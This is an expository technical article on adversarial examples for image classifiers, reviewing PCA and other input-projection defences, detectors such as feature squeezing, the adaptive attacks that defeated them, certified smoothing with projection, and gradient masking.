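Let $d$ be the number of input dimensions, $\ell$ the number that the data leave unused, $m$ the number of hidden neurons, and $k$ the number active for a given image. With high probability, the part of the network's gradient that points out of the subspace has a length of at least

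$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}} .$$

If CIFAR-10 images lay exactly in a 98-dimensional subspace and half the neurons were active, the bound would be about 0.49. The bound is larger when the subspace has fewer dimensions. Melamed and colleagues also prove that a small change outside the subspace can flip the label, and that the same change works for many images.

That second theorem is much narrower than the first, because it requires the unused dimensions to far outnumber the hidden neurons. For images of CIFAR-10's size, the condition allows only about eight neurons. Real images also lie near a flat subspace rather than exactly in it. Still, projection would repair the specific flaw that the theory identifies, because a classifier that never receives the unused directions has no leftover weights there. Two alternatives to projection, starting training from smaller random weights and penalising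 large weights, made the networks in this study more robust.

### How PCA projects an image

Principal component analysis finds the flat subspace that keeps the most variance. Let $X$ be a matrix with one column for each of $n$ training images, after subtracting the average image $\bar{x}$ from each. The covariance matrix, which records how each pair of pixel values varies together, can be factored as

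$$C = \tfrac{1}{n} X X^\top = U \Lambda U^\top .$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, called principal components. The diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the variance $\lambda_i$ of the data along each component, from largest to smallest. To reduce an image to $k$ numbers, the defender keeps only the first $k$ columns, $U_k$, and computes

$$z = U_k^\top (x - \bar{x}).$$

The defender can train a classifier on $z$ directly, or first map it back to an image:

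$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + U_k z .$$

Suppose an image has two neighbouring pixels, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The first component is their shared brightness, with 95% of the variance, and the second is the difference between them. If both pixels are 0.3 above average, keeping only the first component gives $z = 0.42$, and mapping back gives 0.3 for both. If an attacker raises the first pixel by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1, $z$ is still 0.42, so the projection removes the change. If the attacker raises both by 0.1, $z$ rises to 0.57 and the projection keeps the whole change.

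Princeton researchers Bhagoji and Mittal tried both versions of the defence in an early talk, *Dimensionality reduction as a defense against evasion attacks on machine learning classifiers* (2016). In the reconstruction version, the original classifier labels $\hat{x}$. They reasoned that existing attacks put their changes in low-variance directions, which reconstruction removes. In the retraining version, a new classifier learns from the reduced vectors. Here they reasoned that a linear classifier can separate the classes by a wider margin in fewer dimensions.

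Against an attacker unaware of the defence, both versions worked well for a linear classifier on MNIST. The attack made the undefended classifier mislabel 92.3% of digits, compared with 10.4% after reconstruction and 9.4% after retraining. For a neural network, the error rate fell from 96.9% to 33.8% with reconstruction and to 7.2% with retraining. Some of retraining's advantage may come from replacing the network rather than from reducing dimensions. The attacker built the examples to fool the original network, which reconstruction kept, but with retraining they had to transfer to a new one.

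### Do attacks use the late components?

In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) examined where the attacker's change goes. They expressed each image in principal components and divided each coefficient by its usual standard deviation, $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, a step known as whitening. The coefficients of the last components varied much more in adversarial images than in clean ones. Although they proposed a detector, this result became one of the main pieces of evidence for projecting.

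The detector uses only that variance. It takes the coefficients from the 2,500th onwards for CIFAR-10 and from the 700th onwards for MNIST. The table gives the percentage chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 50. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset | One-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100.0 | 92.4 |
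| CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 92.8 |
| MNIST | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Whitening greatly magnifies changes in the late components. If every coefficient changes by 0.1, a component with a standard deviation of 10 moves by a hundredth of a standard deviation, while one with a standard deviation of 0.01 moves by ten standard deviations. On MNIST, every one-step example scored more than ten billion standard deviations above the average clean image, which is only possible because the last components barely vary in clean digits. The experiment shows that these attacks change images along directions in which natural images barely vary, but not that the attacks must do so to succeed.

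Hendrycks and Gimpel did test this second point by adding a penalty to the iterative attack that forced the late coefficients to have a normal variance. On MNIST the attack then found no adversarial examples, and on CIFAR-10 it failed for 92% of images. These failures would be strong evidence that an attack has to leave the manifold only if the search had been thorough, and Carlini and Wagner later evaded the detector with a better attack.

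### Why low-variance directions help the attacker

*Dimensionality Reduction as a Defense against Evasion Attacks on Machine Learning Classifiers* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2017) makes a fuller case for projection. It starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each component by a weight and adds up the results. A component that varies little can affect the decision only if its weight is large. For two components to have equal influence, their weights must be proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of component $i$. The attacker's best change under an L2 budget is proportional to the weights, so it falls mostly on the low-variance components.

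Suppose two components have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 and are equally useful for telling two classes apart. The classifier gives them weights of 1 and 10. For a typical image, each contributes 1 to the score, so the correct class leads by 2. The attacker can lower the score by $\sqrt{1^2+10^2} \approx 10$ per unit of distance, so the label flips at a distance of about 0.2. If the defender drops the second component, the classifier loses half its evidence and the lead shrinks to 1. But the attacker can now lower the score by only 1 per unit, so the label flips at a distance of 1, five times as far as before.

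The weights of a linear classifier trained on MNIST mostly followed this pattern, with large weights on many low-variance components. The main exception was the first component, which had both the largest variance and the largest weight because it separates the classes best.

Bhagoji and colleagues tested the retraining version against white-box attackers, who attacked the projection and classifier together. The researchers aimed to push the nearest adversarial example farther from the input. They did not expect to make such examples impossible or hard to compute. The table shows how much larger a change the attacker needed to get 60% of inputs misclassified. The first four rows are for MNIST, which has 784 dimensions. The last is for 561-dimensional smartphone measurements of activities such as walking or sitting.

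| Classifier | White-box attack | Dimensions kept | Increase in change needed | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Optimal, L2 | 80 | 6 times | 91.5%, 90.6% |
| Neural network | One step, L2 | 40 | 1.5 times | 97.5%, 96.7% |
| Neural network | FGSM | 40 | 2.2 times | 97.5%, 96.7% |
| Neural network | Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 40 | 1.7 times | 97.5%, 96.7% |
| Linear (activity data) | Optimal, L2 | 70 | 1.5 times | 96.7%, 94.4% |

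The sixfold gain for the linear classifier is reliable because the best attack on such a classifier has an exact formula. Adversarial training, by contrast, barely helped the linear classifier. For neural networks, the claim that attackers need about twice the resources is a fair summary of the table, though it slightly overstates the protection against the strongest attack. At the distance where the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the undefended network on 90% of digits, it still fooled the network with projected inputs on 63.8%.

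Even the white-box gains look small compared with those from PGD training. FGSM fooled the projected network on 90% of digits at a budget of 0.23. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network still labelled 89.3% of digits correctly at a budget of 0.3, under a much stronger attack. The two networks had different architectures, so projection doesn't account for the whole gap.

The defence's success again depended on how much the attacker knew. Without the projection, attacks at an L2 distance of 0.5 fooled the linear classifier on 99% of digits. With it, an attacker unaware of the projection fooled the classifier on 2%, and a white-box attacker on about 20%.

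On a convolutional network, the benefit was marginal. Convolutional layers detect patterns in neighbouring pixels, and Bhagoji and colleagues suspect that PCA removes much of the local information these layers use. This is a serious limitation, because the most accurate image classifiers of the time were convolutional.

They also tried shrinking the low-variance components instead of dropping them, by multiplying component $i$ by $\lambda_i^{c/2}$, where $c$ sets the strength. The classifier can still use a shrunken component but needs an even larger weight, and ordinary training discourages large weights. With $c=2$, shrinking protected the neural network about as well as keeping 40 components, and accuracy on unaltered digits fell by only 0.15 points instead of 0.76.

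#### Which components should the defender keep?

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) revisits the idea, comparing ordinary PCA with sparse PCA, in which each component depends on only a few pixels. On MNIST, each sparse component used about 39 of the 784 pixels (5%). They kept 100 to 200 components and trained a small neural network on the projected inputs.

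Under white-box FGSM with a budget of 0.1, accuracy was below 80% with ordinary PCA and above 95% with sparse PCA. At 0.2, accuracy was close to random guessing with ordinary PCA and about 70% with sparse PCA. So discarding at least three-quarters of the dimensions did not make the ordinary PCA classifier robust at that budget.

The reason sparsity helps is easiest to see for a linear classifier with two classes. If $W$ is the projection matrix, $u$ the classifier's weights and $m(x)$ the correct class's lead, the label can't change as long as the L-infinity budget is below

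$$\frac{m(x)}{\|W^\top u\|_1},$$

where the denominator is the sum of the absolute weights on the original pixels. An L-infinity attacker can move every pixel by $\varepsilon$, so a component that draws on many pixels offers more to push against. A component of length 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels can move by $28\varepsilon$, and one spread over 39 pixels by only about $6\varepsilon$. Under an L2 budget both can move by exactly $\varepsilon$, which fits Steunou and colleagues' finding that sparsity helped more against L-infinity attacks than against L2 ones. Since both kinds of PCA reduced the image to the same number of dimensions, that number can't explain the difference.

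### The argument from non-invertibility

Bhagoji and colleagues assumed that a white-box attacker could compute gradients through the projection, whereas Wang and colleagues hoped to prevent this. An attacker might target the transformation and the network together, or might first find a transformed input that fools the classifier and then invert the transformation to get the image that produces it.

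This second route fails if the transformation has no inverse. Suppose it reduces 784 pixels to 100 numbers. An attacker who knows every parameter can still find 100 numbers that the classifier mislabels. But infinitely many sets of 784 pixel values lead to those same 100 numbers, most of them are either invalid images or nothing like the original, and the attacker can't work out from the equations which one to use. If the transformation is also nonlinear, there may be no practical formula for finding even one of them. Wang and colleagues therefore expected the defence to hold even when its design was public. This made it attractive, since many other defences of the period depended on secrecy.

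Wang and colleagues built two versions of the projection defence. DLM maps inputs linearly to fewer dimensions. DrLIM (dimensionality reduction by learning an invariant mapping) is nonlinear, and trains a network to place similar inputs close together and keep dissimilar inputs at least a set distance apart. If DrLIM works as intended, a small change to a digit should barely move its reduced vector, which would be a second source of robustness, separate from non-invertibility. They reported better robustness than earlier defences, with little loss of accuracy.

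Their black-box attacker may well have been unaware of the mapping. Such an attacker never tries to compute a gradient through the mapping, so the test can show whether adversarial examples transfer to the defended model, but not whether the mapping blocks gradients.

Attackers also need only find some image near the original that the model mislabels, whereas the argument assumes they must recover a particular image from its reduced vector. A gradient is enough to search for a mislabelled image. For a linear projection $B$, the gradient with respect to the image is the classifier's gradient multiplied by $B^\top$, which exists even if $B$ has no inverse. Bhagoji and colleagues used this formula for their white-box attacks.

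### What does the network accept?

The manifold argument compares the dimension of the set of natural images with that of the whole image space. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured a third quantity, the dimension of the set of images that a network assigns to a given class with a probability above 0.9.

To sample this set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient that raises the class's probability until it passed 0.9. They then calculated the participation ratio,

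$$\frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the samples along their principal components. If ten components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. A second estimate compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high.

| CIFAR-10 | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
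|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images a standard network accepts | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Images the most robust networks accept | about 250 | about 150 |

The images that the standard network accepts look like static and vary in nearly all of the 3,072 available dimensions. On ImageNet, the images that a standard network accepted had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images of a class.

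Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with lower-dimensional accepted sets had higher robust accuracy. For one of the most robust networks, some classes had participation ratios between 80 and 140. A few of its samples, which had started as noise, were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks can't become fully robust until their accepted sets are about as low-dimensional as natural images.

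The proposed geometric explanation is that a set with more dimensions fills more of the space, so every image is closer to it. In a simplified model where the accepted set is an ellipsoid, each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds one-sixth to the expected squared distance from a random image. The expected distance is about 22 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid and about 7 for a full-dimensional one. The distance falls as the explanation predicts, but 7 is still four times the L2 length of the largest change an 8/255 budget allows, so the model alone doesn't explain why real attacks succeed with such small changes.

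The sampling method also makes the correlation weaker evidence. If a network accepts an image after only a slight change to the starting noise, the samples are still almost pure noise, which varies equally in every direction. So the participation ratio partly measures how far the samples moved from the starting noise, which depends on how easily the network changes its output. None of the experiments reduced the dimension directly to see whether robustness improved.

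Projecting the input doesn't shrink the set of images a classifier accepts, so these results support projection less than they first seem to. They confirm that natural images need few dimensions and that networks respond to many more, but a classifier with projected inputs ignores the discarded directions instead of rejecting images that are unusual in them. Suppose a classifier uses only the first 98 principal components of a CIFAR-10 image. If it accepts an image as a cat, it also accepts every valid image that differs only in the other 2,974 directions, with exactly the same probability. Salvatore and colleagues' sampling procedure would leave the noise in those directions almost untouched, so the participation ratio would probably stay near 3,000.

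This also shows that a high-dimensional accepted set isn't always a weakness. An attacker gains nothing from the 2,974 ignored directions, because changes along them can't affect the label. The classifier's robustness depends on how far an image must move along the other 98 directions before its label changes, and an attacker who knows the projection can use the entire L2 budget there.

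## What happens when the attacker knows about the projection?

An attacker who knows about a linear projection can treat it as the first layer of the classifier and attack the two together. The projection then helps only to the extent that the classifier relied on the discarded directions. In Carlini and Wagner's white-box tests on MNIST, PCA made one weak network almost three times harder to attack but gave a better network no protection.

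### Attacking through the projection

If the classifier computes its loss $\ell$ from PCA's reduced vector, $z = U_k^\top(x-\bar{x})$, a white-box attacker can follow the gradient

$$\nabla_x \ell = U_k \nabla_z \ell .$$

This is a combination of the kept components, so a step along it changes the image only in directions that the projection preserves. Suppose the attacker adds the change $\delta = U_k a$. The columns of $U_k$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so

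$$U_k^\top \delta = a \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_2 = \|a\|_2 .$$

The change reaches the classifier intact. Attacking the projected classifier under an L2 budget is therefore the same as changing the classifier's $k$ inputs directly with the same budget, except that the pixel values must stay valid.

The lack of an inverse, on which Wang and colleagues relied, does not stop such attacks, because the attacker doesn't need to recover any particular image. Once the attacker has found a vector $z'$ that the classifier mislabels, the nearest image that produces it is

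$$x' = x + U_k(z' - z).$$

The same approach works for any matrix $B$ with independent rows if $B^\top(BB^\top)^{-1}$ replaces $U_k$. A nonlinear mapping such as Wang and colleagues' DrLIM has no such formula. But it is a neural network, so the attacker can compute its gradient by backpropagation and search for a mislabelled image without choosing a $z'$.

### A worked example

Suppose a linear classifier multiplies three input coordinates by weights, adds the results to get a score, and gives the correct label if the score is positive. The input is (0, 0.75, 0). The table compares two sets of weights, (1, 2, 10) and (2, 2, 0.5), which both give this input a score of 1.5. The third coordinate is 0, so a defender can drop it without changing the score.

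The smallest L2 change that brings the score down to zero is the score divided by the length of the weight vector.

| Weights | Smallest change, all directions | Smallest change, third dropped | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 10) | $1.5/\sqrt{105} = 0.146$ | $1.5/\sqrt{5} = 0.671$ | 4.6 times |
| (2, 2, 0.5) | $1.5/\sqrt{8.25} = 0.522$ | $1.5/\sqrt{8} = 0.530$ | 1.02 times |

The defender dropped one direction out of three in both cases, so the number of discarded dimensions is a poor predictor of the gain. Projection helps when the classifier puts a lot of weight on directions that natural inputs barely use, but the second classifier put almost no weight on them.

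The example also shows how an oblivious test can mislead. With the first set of weights, an attacker who doesn't know about the projection makes most of the change in the third direction. This change, of length 0.146, would defeat the undefended classifier but lowers the defended score only from 1.5 to 1.43. It would have to be 21 times larger to succeed. An attacker who knows about the projection changes the input by (−0.3, −0.6, 0) instead, which is only 4.6 times the original length.

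### PCA under white-box attack

Carlini and Wagner examined three defences based on PCA in their 2017 study of detectors. They started with Hendrycks and Gimpel's finding that adversarial images have unusually large coefficients on the last principal components. They saw the same pattern on MNIST and then looked for its cause.

MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the pixels around the border are nearly always zero. The last 74 of the 784 components consist mostly of these border pixels, and together they hold less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training images. A typical attack makes some border pixels slightly positive, and even this small change stands out in those components. The signal therefore came from how the digits were framed. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner could not detect a difference between natural and adversarial images.

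This seems to conflict with Hendrycks and Gimpel's success at detecting adversarial images on CIFAR-10, but two differences in method may explain it. Carlini and Wagner used their own attack, which keeps its changes as small as possible. Their formula also averages the size of each coefficient without Hendrycks and Gimpel's whitening step.

A white-box attacker can avoid the detector. Carlini and Wagner restricted their attack to the first $k$ components and left the later ones unchanged, so a detector that uses only the later components cannot distinguish the adversarial image from the original.

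#### Does a classifier on fewer components hold up?

Next they rebuilt Bhagoji and colleagues' defence, in which a classifier learns from the reduced vectors. They used the same kind of MNIST network, with two fully connected hidden layers of 100 units, and trained 26 versions that kept between 9 and 784 components. They then ran a targeted white-box attack on each version. Versions with fewer than 25 components were less accurate, while those with more reached at least 97%.

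The version with 25 components was the hardest to attack, with an average L2 distance to an adversarial example nearly three times as large as for the version with all 784. Bhagoji and colleagues had reported a factor of 1.7 for the Carlini-Wagner attack with 40 components, so their white-box figures do not look inflated.

A developer who wanted robustness on MNIST would have gained more by switching to an ordinary convolutional network than by adding PCA. Even the best projected network was easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network, and an ordinary convolutional network was also more accurate, at 99.5%.

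To separate the effect of the projection from that of the network, Carlini and Wagner tried another of Bhagoji and colleagues' designs. They projected each image, mapped it back to pixels, and trained a convolutional network on the reconstructions. The network reached 99% accuracy when the projection kept at least 25 components, but it was no more robust than one trained on the original images.

The worked example suggests that the reason may be that the fully connected network had large weights on the discarded directions, as in the first row of the table, while the convolutional network had few large weights there, as in the second. Carlini and Wagner did not measure this.

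In their summary, they say the defence adds 0% to the distortion an attacker needs. That figure is fair if the defence is compared with a good convolutional network, but too harsh if compared with the same fully connected network without the projection.

#### PCA inside the network

Xin Li and Fuxin Li proposed applying PCA to the outputs of the convolutional layers instead of to the pixels. A linear classifier examines the components at each layer, and the system accepts an image only if every classifier accepts it. On ImageNet, the first classifier caught 80% of examples made with Szegedy and colleagues' attack, without rejecting any natural images.

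Carlini and Wagner trained and tested the detectors on adversarial examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack. On MNIST, the first classifier caught 62% of the adversarial examples but also rejected 37% of the natural images. On CIFAR-10, it caught 56% of the adversarial examples and rejected 40% of the natural images. Later classifiers can only add to the false alarms, and the full system rejected 92% of natural images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. The defence therefore failed even against an attacker who did not know about it.

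### Feature squeezing

Other defences simplify an image without using PCA. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used three such "squeezers". One rounds each pixel value to fewer levels, one replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and one averages similar patches of the image. The network classifies the image before and after squeezing, and the detector compares the two lists of probabilities:

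$$\text{score} = \|p(x) - p(x_{\text{squeezed}})\|_1 .$$

The score lies between 0 and 2. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 on the original image, but 0.2 and 0.8 after squeezing. The score is then 1.4. With several squeezers, the detector takes the largest score and rejects the image if that score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would reject about 5% of natural images.

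Against oblivious attackers, the best combinations caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every example from the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack but only 21% of those from FGSM. Xu and colleagues suspected that squeezing removes small changes well but large ones badly, and FGSM makes larger changes. An earlier note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reported detection accuracies of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 for Carlini-Wagner attacks, which it called the best known at the time.

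#### The same attack with a larger margin

Much of that success depended on the Carlini-Wagner attack's margin, $\kappa$, which was set to 10 in the tests of feature squeezing. Sharma and Chen (2018) raised it in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, without otherwise adapting the attack to the detector. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the share of attacks that both fooled the network and got past the detector rose from 32% at $\kappa=10$ to 78% at 30 and 100% at 70. On MNIST it rose from 0% at 10 to 87% at 40.

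This required an attacker who ignored the detector to make larger, more visible changes. The average L2 distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.27 at $\kappa=10$, 0.71 at 30 and 2.83 at 70, compared with the usual limit of 0.5.

#### An attack designed for the detector

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, designed attacks for feature squeezing. The median filter was simple to attack because they could build it into the network and compute gradients through it. Rounding was harder because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. They ran the usual attack on the network without rounding, from several random starting points, and checked after every step whether the rounded image also fooled the network. For each image, they kept the successful adversarial version closest to the original.

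The table gives the average L2 distance to an adversarial example. All these attacks succeeded on every image. Rounding limited each pixel value to two levels on MNIST and eight on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median filter | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Rounding | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Joint detector with both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filter gave no protection. On MNIST, rounding to two levels made the attacker's changes nearly three times larger, but most of that increase disappeared with four levels, where the distance was 1.69.

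The CIFAR-10 figure for rounding must overstate the smallest change needed to fool that defence. An example that gets past the joint detector must produce similar probabilities with and without rounding, so it will nearly always fool the rounding defence too. He and colleagues found such examples at an average distance of 0.601, which is below the figure for rounding alone. Their attack on rounding must therefore have missed closer examples, probably because it had no gradient that took account of the defence. The joint detector gave the CIFAR-10 examples that got past it an average score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 it gave unaltered images.

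#### The defenders' reply

Xu and colleagues responded in the final version of their paper by running He and colleagues' attack on their own MNIST network, with a threshold of 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The attack now succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted as success, and on 24–44% when it had to produce a particular wrong label.

They also objected that the attack set no limit on how much it could change each pixel. In the successful untargeted examples, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, and many of the images looked obviously suspicious. When they limited the changes to 0.3, the success rate fell to 1%.

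The objection is reasonable, but the test was weak. Xu and colleagues appear to have let the attack make changes of any size and then clipped the resulting examples, which can ruin an example that depended on larger changes. A fairer test would run an attack that keeps its changes within 0.3 from the start.

The defence should still give some real protection on MNIST, because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. With two levels, it rounds every value to 0 or 1 at a cutoff of 0.5, so a change of 0.3 can't push a pixel across the cutoff if its value is below 0.2 or above 0.8. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 photographs aren't concentrated at the extremes in this way, and Xu and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on those images.

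Making the cutoff random reduced the unlimited attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. An attacker who allowed for three possible cutoffs at once raised it back to 46.5%, with even larger changes to the input.

### Do several weak defences make a strong one?

Feature squeezing already combines defences meant to complement each other, since rounding removes small changes to many pixels and the median filter removes large changes to a few. He and colleagues tested two more combinations.

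Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné proposed adding specialists to a general classifier. Their MNIST system has 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits. A change that fools one specialist is supposed to leave others in disagreement, which lowers the system's confidence and lets it reject the image. Warren He and colleagues attacked the general classifier and the relevant specialists together by adding up their losses. They succeeded on every image, at an average L2 distance of 3.87. Attacks that reached similarly high confidence on a single classifier needed 3.65, so the specialists increased the required distance by only 6%.

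The other combination used three unrelated CIFAR-10 detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Gong and colleagues' separate network and Metzen and colleagues' detector on the inner layers were both trained on adversarial examples. The third, by Feinman and colleagues, flags images whose internal representations are unlike those of the training images. He and colleagues attacked the combination by treating the largest of the three outputs as the output of a single detector. The average distance rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three, which is still too small to see.

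One reason for the small gain is that the detectors share weaknesses. Examples built to evade only Gong et al.'s detector also evaded Feinman et al.'s 96% of the time and Metzen et al.'s 43% of the time. Adding a second detector does little when examples that evade the first usually evade the second too.

### JPEG and other fixed transforms

JPEG compression resembles projection. It splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and expresses each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a constant and rounds the result. The rounding sets the strengths of many fine patterns to zero and is the only step without a usable gradient.

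*Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations* (Shaham, Garritano and colleagues, 2018) compared JPEG compression with PCA, wavelets and a filter that removes fine detail. It used 1,000 photographs from a 2017 defence competition and applied each transform to the input of an Inception-v3 network, without retraining the network.

When the attacker had the network's gradients but did not know about the transform, JPEG matched or beat the other transforms in most tests. The transforms reduced the network's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.6% to 88.3% with JPEG and to 79.6% with PCA computed separately for each photograph.

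For a white-box attacker, Shaham and colleagues derived a "filtered gradient" attack. If the columns of $D$ are the patterns that the transform keeps, the attacker replaces the network's gradient with

$$D D^\top \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),$$

which contains only those patterns. They also tried BPDA, which for these transforms means computing the gradient at the transformed image and using it as if the transform had changed nothing. JPEG came out best under both attacks.

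This is weak evidence that JPEG is robust, because both attacks took only one FGSM step. Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained network had also resisted single-step attacks but not attacks with many steps.

### A PCA defence that defeated the Carlini-Wagner attack

*PCA as a defense against some adversaries* (Gupte, Banburski and Poggio, 2022) describes a more recent PCA defence, which corrected every Carlini-Wagner example in one test but did much worse against FGSM. The defence treats the rows of a single photograph as the data points for PCA and removes that photograph's components one at a time, starting with the least important, until the network's label changes. If a separate detector has classified the photograph as adversarial, the system outputs the new label.

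The table shows how often the new label was correct for adversarial photographs. The network was a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and the test used 500 photographs. Budgets are on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.03 is about 8/255.

| Attack | Budget | Correct label recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | none | 100% |
| PGD, 80 steps | 0.01 | 55.5% |
| PGD, 80 steps | 0.05 | 37.6% |
| FGSM | 0.03 | 28.1% |
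| FGSM | 0.1 | 11.1% |
| FGSM | 0.5 | 1.6% |

This order reverses the usual ranking, in which FGSM is the weakest of the three attacks. Gupte and colleagues attributed it to the Carlini-Wagner attack's small margin, which usually leaves the correct label just behind the wrong one, so that removing a few components is enough to swap them. Most of the effect didn't require PCA, since taking the network's second-ranked label gave the correct answer for 96.4% of the Carlini-Wagner examples. FGSM uses its whole perturbation budget and changes many logits at once, so the correct label is often no longer second.

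PCA did do better than taking the network's second choice against the other attacks. The second choice recovered only 6.4% of labels under FGSM at the smallest budget, and 10.2% under PGD. The result for Carlini-Wagner examples also depended on the network, and fell to 83.4% on another network, VGG-11.

None of these attacks was adaptive. Gupte and colleagues themselves suspect that an attacker who knew about the defence could get around it. Such an attacker could try a larger $\kappa$, which had worked against feature squeezing, or a change that puts a second wrong label ahead of the correct one. The components depend on the photograph, so the attacker's change would also alter the projection, which complicates the gradient but does not remove it.

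### A projection with a proof

The best reply to white-box attacks is a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) gives such a guarantee for PCA projection. The work was partly motivated by an earlier defence that kept only an image's strongest frequency components, and that Tramèr and others had broken in 2020 with an adaptive attack.

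They build on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times, averages the classifier's probabilities and picks the label with the highest average. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this label stays the same if the input changes by less than a radius $R$ in L2 distance. The radius is larger when the classifier is more confident on the noisy inputs. In practice, the defender estimates the average from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, and the system abstains when the estimate is too uncertain.

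Pfrommer and colleagues first project the image onto its leading principal components and add the noise to the reduced vector. They then map each noisy vector back to an image and classify it. If smoothing certifies the reduced vector with radius $R$, the label of the original image stays the same for every change $\delta$ with

$$\|U^\top \delta\|_2 \le R ,$$

where the columns of $U$ are the kept components. The proof is short. The change moves the reduced vector by exactly $U^\top\delta$, and the rest of the system depends on nothing else.

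The certified region is a ball in the kept directions, extended without limit in the discarded ones. An attacker therefore gains nothing by changing the input along the discarded directions, even as far as the pixel range allows. The region also contains the ordinary ball $\|\delta\|_2 \le R$, because orthogonal projection never makes a vector longer.

#### How much does the guarantee add?

On CIFAR-10, Pfrommer and colleagues kept 450 of the 3,072 components. Accuracy on unaltered images was 85.8%, compared with 87.8% for ordinary smoothing. They measured success by the volume of the certified region, and the median volume was about $10^{1202}$ times larger than with ordinary smoothing.

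This number is less impressive than it sounds, because volumes in 3,072 dimensions magnify small differences. A ball with a radius about 2.5 times larger would have the same advantage. The certified radii in the kept directions were very similar to those of ordinary smoothing, so nearly all the extra volume lies in directions the projection discards.

The discarded directions are a weakness of ordinary networks. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked a network without the projection and allowed changes only in the low-variance directions, which hold the last 1% of CIFAR-10's variance. The attack matched the success of ordinary PGD only with an L-infinity budget about four times larger. This attack took 5 steps, compared with PGD's 40, so the true gap may be smaller. An attacker who could change the image in any direction would still do better by using the other directions too.

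They also measured accuracy under attacks that could change the discarded directions freely within an L-infinity budget but could change the kept directions only up to a given L2 length. The table shows the results for 500 CIFAR-10 images.

| Length allowed in kept directions | Ordinary smoothing, 8/255 | With projection, 8/255 | Ordinary smoothing, 32/255 | With projection, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
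| 0 | 76% | 79% | 59% | 79% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 69% | 50% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 58% | 39% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 34% | 35% | 20% | 35% |

Raising the L-infinity budget from 8/255 to 32/255 did not affect the projected classifier, as expected from the proof. But its accuracy fell from 79% to 35% as the attacker could make larger changes in the kept directions. At the usual budget of 8/255, its lead over ordinary smoothing was at most four points.

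## How can a defence stop gradient attacks without being robust?

An attack that follows a gradient can fail because the gradient is zero, random or misleading, even if adversarial examples lie close by. Researchers call this gradient masking. In 2018, two research teams independently found that most of the reported robustness of several new defences came from gradient masking or other weaknesses in the attacks used to test them. PGD training kept nearly all of its reported robustness under the same scrutiny.

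### Gradient masking

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "gradient masking". Its example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image. The label changes in jumps, so an attacker has no gradient to follow, yet adversarial examples built on a smoothed version of the classifier often fool the original.

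A thought experiment in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) illustrates the same point. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 99.9% probability of being an aeroplane and 0.1% of being a cat. Small changes to the photograph shift those probabilities, and the attacker can use the shifts to choose further changes. If the owner makes the classifier output only its top label, small changes have no visible effect and the gradient disappears. But the classifier still labels as "cat" every altered photograph of an aeroplane that it mistook for a cat before.

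The attacker can recover the missing gradient directions by training a substitute model on the labels the target returns. Papernot's team did this to a digit classifier hosted by Amazon, without access to its gradients. After 800 queries, FGSM examples built on the substitute fooled Amazon's model 96% of the time, with a perturbation budget of 0.3.

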